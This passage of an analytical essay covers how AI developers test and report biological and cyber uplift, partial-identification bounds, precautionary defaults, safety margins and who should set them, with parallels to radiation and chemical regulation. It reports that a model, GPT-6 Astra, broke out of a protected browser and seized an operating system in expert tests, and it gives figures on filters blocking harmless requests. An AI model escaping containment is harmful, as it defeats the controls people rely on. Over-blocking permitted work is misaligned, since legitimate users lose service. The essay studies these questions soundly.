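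Reed and colleagues applied the standard, which they counted as 23 criteria, to the three reports from 2025. Eight criteria were fully met, and 16 at least partly met, by at least one report for at least one test. No report met the other seven, which included giving sample questions and stating what would have disproved the conclusion. On their best-documented tests, Google DeepMind at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, OpenAI 11 of 20, and Anthropic 11 of 23. All three reports predate the standard, and Reed and colleagues caution that they may not represent current practice. Their impression was that reports were becoming more detailed.

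The advice on human trials is provisional and has no scoring system. It recommends that researchers describe:

- how they chose the task, and whether they consulted experts;
- what they meant by "novice", and how they recruited participants;
- what they did to stop the control group from using AI, and any notable breaches;
- which models, safeguards and tools participants had, and what training in AI they received.

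The details of how a trial was run can change how a reader interprets it. If only the AI group receives training, its members might also learn some biology, which would inflate the measured uplift. In a shared laboratory, one person can contaminate equipment and ruin someone else's samples. STREAM also refers researchers to established guidelines for reporting medical trials.

The standard measures how fully developers report their tests, not how good the tests are. A developer could describe a badly designed benchmark in full and get a perfect score, so the score does not show whether a model is safe. The first version also leaves out cyberattacks.

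### What practitioners advise

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 and published the latest version of their findings in May 2026. One interviewee said it was often hard to tell from a system card whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise. Another suggested asking domain experts and decision-makers before a trial how well its task represents the real one, and recording what they think each possible result would mean. They would then be less able to change their interpretation to suit the result.

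For sensitive trials, the practitioners proposed giving different audiences different levels of detail. A security agency could read the full methods while the public saw a summary. Before they start, researchers can also negotiate a right to publish, but those who depend on the developer for access to the model may have little bargaining power.

Paskov and colleagues conclude that no single trial can settle whether a system is safe. They want policy to rest on several studies with different designs whose results agree. Where the technology changes faster than researchers can run trials, they want those studies combined with forecasts and scenarios. They warn that weak or poorly explained trials could create false confidence or lead to needlessly burdensome rules. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how developers' own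 staff use trial results.

Agreement between studies is reassuring only if the studies have different weaknesses. Ten trials with students would greatly reduce the role of chance, but all ten would rely on the assumption that students gain as much from AI as attackers do.

### Reporting the bounds first

The economist Charles Manski has spent decades on problems that larger studies can't solve. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he criticises "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data. One type is "dueling certitudes", in which analysts make contradictory predictions from different assumptions. The earlier estimates that AI adds 20,000 or 10 million capable people would be an example if two analysts each presented one as fact. Another type is "wishful extrapolation", in which analysts rely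 on untenable assumptions to go beyond the data.

Manski's alternative is partial identification, which means reporting every answer consistent with the data and a stated set of assumptions, usually as a range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes how analysts start with the data alone, then add assumptions and report how each changes the range. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) explains this order by his "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

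In an invented example of the method, a very large trial finds that AI raises volunteers' success rate from 5 to 10 per cent, an uplift of 5 percentage points. Of the people who might attempt an attack, 60 per cent resemble the volunteers closely enough to gain the same amount. The other 40 per cent have different training or more time, and nobody has tested them.

Without further assumptions, the untested people could all succeed with AI and all fail without it, an uplift of 100 points. The reverse is also possible, an uplift of −100. The analyst calculates the overall uplift for both extremes:

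- lowest: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−100) = −37 points
- highest: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 100 = +43 points

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) fills in missing ratings of academic reviewers the same way, first with the lowest possible score and then with the highest. The next table adds assumptions about the untested people one at a time.

| Assumptions so far | Uplift among untested people, in points | Overall uplift, in points |
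|---|---|---|
| None | −100 to +100 | −37 to +43 |
| AI makes nobody less likely to succeed | 0 to +100 | +3 to +43 |
| At most 30 per cent of them could succeed with AI | 0 to +30 | +3 to +15 |
| Their uplift is within 10 points of the volunteers' | 0 to +15 | +3 to +9 |
| Their uplift equals the volunteers' | +5 | +5 |

The third assumption, the 10-point limit, is an example of bounded variation. As *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) explains, Manski and the economist John Pepper replaced the assumption that two groups are the same with a weaker one, that they differ by no more than a set amount. If several such limits are too tight, they may rule out every answer, which means at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

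Suppose again that the threshold is 10 points. A developer that reported only the last row would say that the model is well below it. The full table shows that neither the trial alone nor the first two assumptions can rule out an uplift above the threshold. The conclusion depends on assuming that the groups differ by at most 10 points, and the trial provides no evidence for that. The developer could instead tell its board that the model is below the threshold unless untested attackers gain more than 17.5 points. At that figure, the overall uplift is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 17.5 = 10 points. The board could then question a specific assumption, and researchers would know what evidence would overturn the conclusion.

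Real trials add sampling error. With only 100 people per group, the volunteers' own uplift could be as high as 12.3 points. Under the first three assumptions, the top of the overall range would then rise from 9 to about 16 points, above the threshold. The 60 per cent figure is also an assumption, because nobody has measured how many attackers resemble trial volunteers. If none do, the trial data alone cannot rule out any level of uplift among attackers.

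Manski also applies the method to drug doses. If a drug's benefits and side effects both rise with the dose, trials of a few doses set limits on the effects of other doses. The same reasoning would apply to AI models if more capable models always helped at least as much as less capable ones. Suppose one model gives an uplift of 5 points and a stronger one gives 12. A model between them in ability would give between 5 and 12. A model stronger than both would give at least 12, with no useful upper limit. A developer needs an upper limit to rule out danger in its newest model.

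Manski writes that many researchers dislike reporting ranges and prefer single estimates, even when these rest on fragile assumptions. A board may share that preference, since a range from −37 to +43 points is little help in deciding whether to release a model. He argues that people who disagree about strong assumptions can often accept a conclusion based on weak ones, and that scientists who want to be trusted should say what they do not know. If the range still includes the threshold after analysts apply every assumption the board finds credible, more analysis of the same data will not show which side of the threshold the true value is on, and the decision depends on how cautious the board wants to be.

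## How cautious defaults should be, and who should choose them

If the plausible range for a model's uplift includes the threshold, a developer can treat the model as either safe or dangerous until tests show otherwise. Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen the cautious option for some of their models. Each company wrote its own rule for making this choice and decides when the rule applies.

### Over the threshold until ruled out

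Anthropic groups its precautions into AI Safety Levels. A model needs the higher level if it reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that it is sufficiently far below one. Anthropic explained this rule when it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3. All its earlier models had run under level 2. Opus 4 had done clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on key tests, so Anthropic could not rule out that it needed level 3, but did rule out that it needed anything stricter. Anthropic also chose level 3 so that it could develop and refine the new safeguards before they became essential. It may loosen them if it later concludes that Opus 4 is below the threshold, but it did not specify in its announcement how much evidence that would take.

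In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs, as High for biological and chemical risk. It had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how it defines High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed results:

- On questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, the system did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40 per cent.
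- On finding errors in laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median PhD scientist, who scored 42 per cent.
- On ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while the older o3 averaged 1.5.
- Seven experts who used it for three to five hours thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

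OpenAI's main reason for the rating was that several small improvements could together take a model over the threshold. Suppose each of five successive models adds 2 percentage points of uplift, and the tests cannot reliably detect a change smaller than 5. Comparing each model only with the previous one could then miss a total rise of 10 points.

OpenAI did not apply the same caution to cyberattacks. It rated ChatGPT agent below High in that category because the agent's results were similar to o3's, even though it considered those results likely lower bounds too. In biology, it had already judged its earlier models to be "on the cusp" of High. The cautious default therefore seems to apply only when a model is already near a threshold, and OpenAI decides what counts as near. OpenAI repeated the biological rating in almost the same words when it released GPT-5.

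The most recent example is GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the level above High. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

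Twenty-five days later, OpenAI formally rated Astra as Critical. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra solved far more of the new test than its predecessor did, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that in expert-led tests, the model broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

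The default for Astra applied only briefly, because OpenAI could reach a firmer conclusion by running the model against real software. Nobody can run an equivalent test for a biological weapon, so a precautionary rating in biology may last for years without anyone learning whether it was right.

### Safety margins in the European Code

In its voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the European Union asks developers to allow for what their tests might miss. Developers can use the Code to comply with the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who led the drafting of its safety chapter, say in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website that the European Commission appointed them as independent experts.

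A developer that follows the Code has to quantify a safety margin before releasing a model, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The margin should allow for gaps in the evaluations and for users getting around the safeguards. Under the commitment reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, developers also set their own criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether to go ahead. Two developers with the same test results could therefore allow very different margins.

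The size of the margin determines how large a trial a developer would need. Suppose a developer's limit is an uplift of 10 percentage points. It might halve the limit because testers may have missed some ability, and halve it again because users may evade safeguards. Or it might divide the limit by 10 for each unknown, as toxicologists do. The table shows how many people a trial would need for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out an uplift above the reduced limit, if 5 per cent succeed with or without AI.

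| Safety margin | Largest acceptable uplift in the trial | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | about 75 |
| 2 × 2 | 2.5 points | about 1,200 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.1 points | about 745,000 |

A cautious default normally gives developers a reason to run better trials, because the stricter safeguards stay in place until a trial rules out danger, which a small trial cannot do. Under the opposite default, a developer would benefit from running a trial too small to find anything. But a cautious default no longer provides this incentive if the margin is so large that no feasible trial could satisfy it. A developer who would need 745,000 people per group has little reason to run the trial instead of accepting the safeguards.

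### The argument for caution, premise by premise

The argument for treating an uncertain model as dangerous has three premises:

1. Severe harm is irreversible, while a developer can relax a safeguard later.
2. Tests understate what a model can do.
3. A false alarm costs less than a missed danger.

Nobody can undo an epidemic, and a developer cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, once someone has stolen them. The thief can then run the model without its safeguards. Anthropic's level 3 therefore includes a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

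Even irreversible harm has to be likely enough to justify precaution, and critics argue that the evidence for this is thin. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) reviewed the published studies and concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. The studies that compared AI with the internet, including RAND's and OpenAI's from 2024, found no clear gain from AI. They also tested only access to information, while an attacker also needs skills and materials that, by some estimates, only 30,000 people in the world have.

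Those studies were small and used old models, so they are weak evidence that today's models are safe. The criticism of the methods still applies, because nobody has yet measured AI's effect on a whole attack. This criticism matters most for burdensome precautions. Limited evidence may be enough to justify a narrow filter, but stopping a model's release for a year should require much more evidence.

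The second premise is usually true of benchmark scores, and OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound. But some errors make scores overstate a model's capability. A model that can browse the web may find a test's answers online, and OpenAI lowered one of o3's published scores after removing more cases of this kind.

Even an accurate measure of a model's ability may overstate what an attacker could do with it, because the attacker may still lack manual skill or a laboratory. Ho and Berg reply that virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles, and that many people already have access to equipment. The second premise is therefore stronger for cyberattacks, where the model can do most of the work, than for biology, where a person has to.

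How much harm a false alarm does depends on the precaution it triggers. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote on X that releasing ChatGPT agent without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company could not be sure of the danger (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Those safeguards mostly affected people who asked about dangerous biology. Anthropic similarly aimed its level 3 filters at a narrow class of requests and reported only a moderate increase in computing costs.

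Astra's safeguards have greater drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and warned that the checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. The checks can also stop people who are trying to find and fix flaws before attackers use them. If a delay leaves a hospital's network unprotected, the false alarm contributes to irreversible harm.

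False alarms can also reduce users' trust. Suppose 10 of 10 million requests are dangerous, and a filter blocks 9 of them along with 1 in every 1,000 harmless requests. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 1,100 for each dangerous one it blocks. These figures are invented, but any filter for a very rare danger has this problem, and users who often encounter false alarms may come to see the warnings as a nuisance.

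Ratings can similarly lose their value if a developer gives every new model the same precautionary rating, because outsiders then cannot use the rating to tell which models are more dangerous. One remedy is to keep "not ruled out" separate from "confirmed", as OpenAI did with Astra, and to set a date for reviewing any model that stays "not ruled out".

### How caution compounds

An assessment that is slightly cautious at every step can be extremely cautious overall. Suppose an analyst estimates risk by multiplying five uncertain factors, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success. For each factor, the analyst uses the 95th percentile, a value that the true one has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. The final estimate can then have much less than a 5 per cent chance of being too low, although many readers would assume that the chance is still 5 per cent.

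The actual chance is about 1 in 8,500 if the factors are independent, equally uncertain and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms:

1. The 95th percentile of each factor is 1.645 standard deviations above its middle value.
2. Five of these add up to 5 × 1.645 = 8.22 standard deviations of a single factor.
3. The errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only √5, or 2.24, times that of one factor.
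4. The estimate is therefore 8.22 / 2.24 = 3.68 standard deviations above the middle of the total, which is the 99.99th percentile.

The next table shows how this changes the estimate when each factor's 95th percentile is ten times its median.

| Number of factors | Estimate with every factor at its 95th percentile | True 95th percentile of the product | Chance that the true value is higher than the estimate |
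|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times the median | 10 times | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 100 times | 26 times | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 times | 54 times | about 1 in 460 |
| 5 | 100,000 times | 172 times | about 1 in 8,500 |

With five factors, the estimate is about 580 times higher than the analyst probably intended. Setting each factor at only about its 77th percentile would put the overall estimate at the 95th.

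The safety case that Clymer and colleagues wrote for a hypothetical developer requires caution at several steps. The people who test the safeguards must be more competent on average than the attackers. The tested safeguards must not be stronger than the real ones, and the estimates for account bans and other protections must be cautious. The uplift model must also be cautious and cover the worst case, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. Each requirement is sensible by itself, but a board that sees only a high final risk estimate cannot tell whether it reflects a dangerous model or accumulated caution.

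The calculation holds only if errors in the five factors are independent. If the same mistake affects all five, they may all be too low, and in the extreme case the estimate is at the 95th percentile. A better method is to keep the full range for every factor, simulate the total as Righetti did, and choose how cautious to be only once, at the end, when the board can make that choice openly.

### Choosing between two errors

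After the analysis is finished, someone still has to choose under uncertainty. Manski compares several rules for making that choice, and an invented example can illustrate them. A developer can release a model with ordinary or strict safeguards but does not know whether the model is dangerous. The numbers are the overall benefit to society, in arbitrary units.

| Choice | If the model is dangerous | If the model is not dangerous |
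|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safeguards | −100 | +20 |
| Strict safeguards | −10 | +12 |

A developer that relies on its central estimate considers only the more likely column. If it thinks the model is probably harmless, it chooses ordinary safeguards, because 20 is better than 12.

Expected value uses both columns, weighted by their probabilities. At a 5 per cent chance of danger, ordinary safeguards are worth 14 on average and strict ones 10.9. At 10 per cent, the values are 8 and 9.8. Strict safeguards become better at about 8 per cent, and few people would claim to know whether the probability is above or below that figure.

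A cautious default needs no probability estimate. It selects strict safeguards because their worst result is −10, whereas the worst result of the alternative is −100. Economists call this rule maximin because it maximises the minimum result.

Minimax regret also works without a probability, but it counts both kinds of mistake. Regret is the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved in the same situation, and the rule picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest. Ordinary safeguards produce a regret of 90 if the model is dangerous, and strict safeguards produce a regret of 8 if it is harmless, so the rule picks strict safeguards.

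Maximin and minimax regret can disagree. If ordinary safeguards with a dangerous model led to −15 instead of −100, maximin would still choose strict safeguards, since −10 is better than −15. The largest regret would be 5 for ordinary safeguards and 8 for strict ones, so minimax regret would choose ordinary safeguards. Manski prefers minimax regret because a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever turns out to be true.

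Manski also shows that the best choice under this rule can be to give different people different treatments. In the original table, giving about 8 per cent of users ordinary safeguards and the rest strict ones would reduce the largest regret from 8 to about 7.3. This improvement is small, and it assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of users with easier access. That assumption could fail if even one attacker with ordinary safeguards shared what the model provided. OpenAI's plan for Astra should work better than a random mixture, because it initially gives the most advanced cyber capabilities to a selected group of testers.

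Minimax regret still requires judgement, since someone has to fill in the table. If a board member adds a scenario in which the model causes a loss of a million units, the rule will select strict safeguards, however improbable the scenario is. Whoever decides which scenarios are credible therefore strongly influences the result.

### Who decides: the radiation order

The US government has tried to change a decades-old default in radiation protection. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to "reconsider reliance on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model". The order also covered a rule based on that model that requires nuclear operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when it is already below the legal limit. One aim of the order was to raise US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

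According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, the order was not a response to new health data. Only four years earlier, the Commission had rejected petitions to abandon the linear model. The essay says the order instructed the Commission to adopt "determinate radiation limits", which it interprets as limits based on a threshold. Pillsbury, a law firm, quotes weaker wording that tells the Commission to "specifically consider adopting" them.

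The Commission published its proposed rule on 15 July 2026. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, calls it potentially the most significant revision of these standards since 1991. The proposal keeps the linear model, as Zhang (2026) reported for the American Institute of Physics, but replaces the ALARA requirement with a requirement that operators take specific actions as doses approach the limits. The dose limits stay the same, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* would let workers exceed some annual limits under a planned extension and would allow case-by-case exceptions to the limits for the public.

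The Commission argues partly that "reasonably achievable" is too vague. Inspectors have to judge what it means, and the Commission believes this has led to excessive caution and inconsistent enforcement. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that it was removing "unnecessary ambiguity", as quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. The Commission also estimates that the change would save industry about $9.5 million a year.

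Critics think the Commission gave in to pressure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) points out that the Commission confirmed the science behind the linear model while weakening the protections based on it. According to Pappas's *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (2026), people who live near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now.

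The critics are right that the proposal separates the scientific assumption from its usual consequence. Suppose the limit is 50 units and workers' average dose rises from 5 to 10. Even if everyone stays within the limit, the linear model predicts twice as many cancers from the radiation. A regulator that accepts the model but drops ALARA accepts that possible increase in return for clearer or cheaper rules. That can be a legitimate risk-management decision, but no study of low doses can show whether it is right.

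The public had until 31 August 2026 to comment. McDermott (2026) reported for the Associated Press that in late July the Commission expected to finish its radiation rules in the coming months, and that the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. In November the Commission published a final rule under the same presidential order, but that rule covered legal challenges to nuclear licences, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*.

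The president also gained more influence over the process. In a February letter, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) explained that another order had subjected its rules to the government's central regulatory review, which changed how and when it could consult outsiders.

### Politics inside the assessment

A similar dispute at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is over who assesses the risks. For nearly forty years, EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) programme has produced the federal government's main assessments of how dangerous individual chemicals are. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes an internal memo in which the agency's deputy administrator told staff to stop using IRIS. EPA's policy offices would do the assessments instead. Chris Frey, who led EPA's research arm under President Biden, objected that this would let decisions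 determine the science.

In 2008, long before the memo, the US Government Accountability Office warned that IRIS was at serious risk of becoming obsolete because EPA could not finish credible assessments on time. Delay is a good reason to set deadlines or hire more scientists, but it does not explain why the offices that write the rules should also estimate the risks, which is the kind of mixing the Red Book warned about.

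Other critics think that separating assessment from policy could never keep politics out. *De-Risking Environmental Law* (Boyd, 2024) argues that risk assessment has worked mainly as a "political technology" for restraining regulators. Political disagreements become technical ones about models and uncertainty, which can continue indefinitely because someone can always ask for more research. EPA's reassessment of the cancer risk from dioxin, a toxic pollutant, went on for more than thirty years and produced estimates that differed a thousandfold. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader made an earlier version of this complaint when he called risk assessment a movement toward "massive overcomplication and overabstraction".

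Boyd's criticism is strongest where a regulator cannot act until the assessment is complete. The default during those thirty years then favours whoever benefits from inaction, even if every assumption is cautious. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead kept strict safeguards in place for some models while they continue testing. A default should therefore cover what happens during an investigation as well as how to interpret its result.

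Abandoning quantitative assessment would not remove the politics either, because officials would still have to decide which chemicals to restrict, and they would state fewer reasons that others could challenge. The essay on forever chemicals claims that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions". The radiation case supports this only in part. Under pressure from the president over the default, the Commission kept the scientific assumption but changed the rules that depended on it.

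### Developers who choose for themselves

AI developers have more control over their defaults than the EPA or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over theirs. OpenAI's ratings come from its Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy. OpenAI chose the thresholds, ran most of the tests, decided when Astra had crossed a threshold, and judged its own safeguards good enough for release.

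Ho and Berg point out that developers have an incentive to test too little or underreport danger, because a high rating brings extra safeguards that slow them down. The precautionary ratings show that developers do not always follow this incentive. *Risky Business*, from the biosecurity organisation NTI, praised the rating of ChatGPT agent as a model for the industry. But a rating only protects people if its safeguards work. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the same release, criticises OpenAI's security standard for High models as vague and says that outsiders have practically no way to disprove a claim to have met it.

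The best argument for letting developers choose the defaults is speed. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra the day after forming it, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took more than a year to propose a change to its radiation rules. An AI model may be obsolete before a public agency finishes collecting comments. Developers also know their models better than anyone else.

Speed matters much more in applying a default than in writing one, though. A government could decide in advance how large a safety margin developers must use, what evidence would let them remove a safeguard, and what they must do while the evidence is incomplete. A developer could still apply those rules overnight, and an outside body could check any exceptions afterwards. This would expose the rules to some of the political pressure seen in the radiation case, but also give people outside the company a chance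 to object before a rule affected a particular model.

They have good reason to want that chance, because they bear most of the losses. If a developer is too cautious, security researchers and other legitimate users lose a useful tool, and if it is not cautious enough, the victims of an attack may be people who never used the model. A company that fills in the invented table on its own is deciding how much benefit some people should lose to reduce the risk to others.
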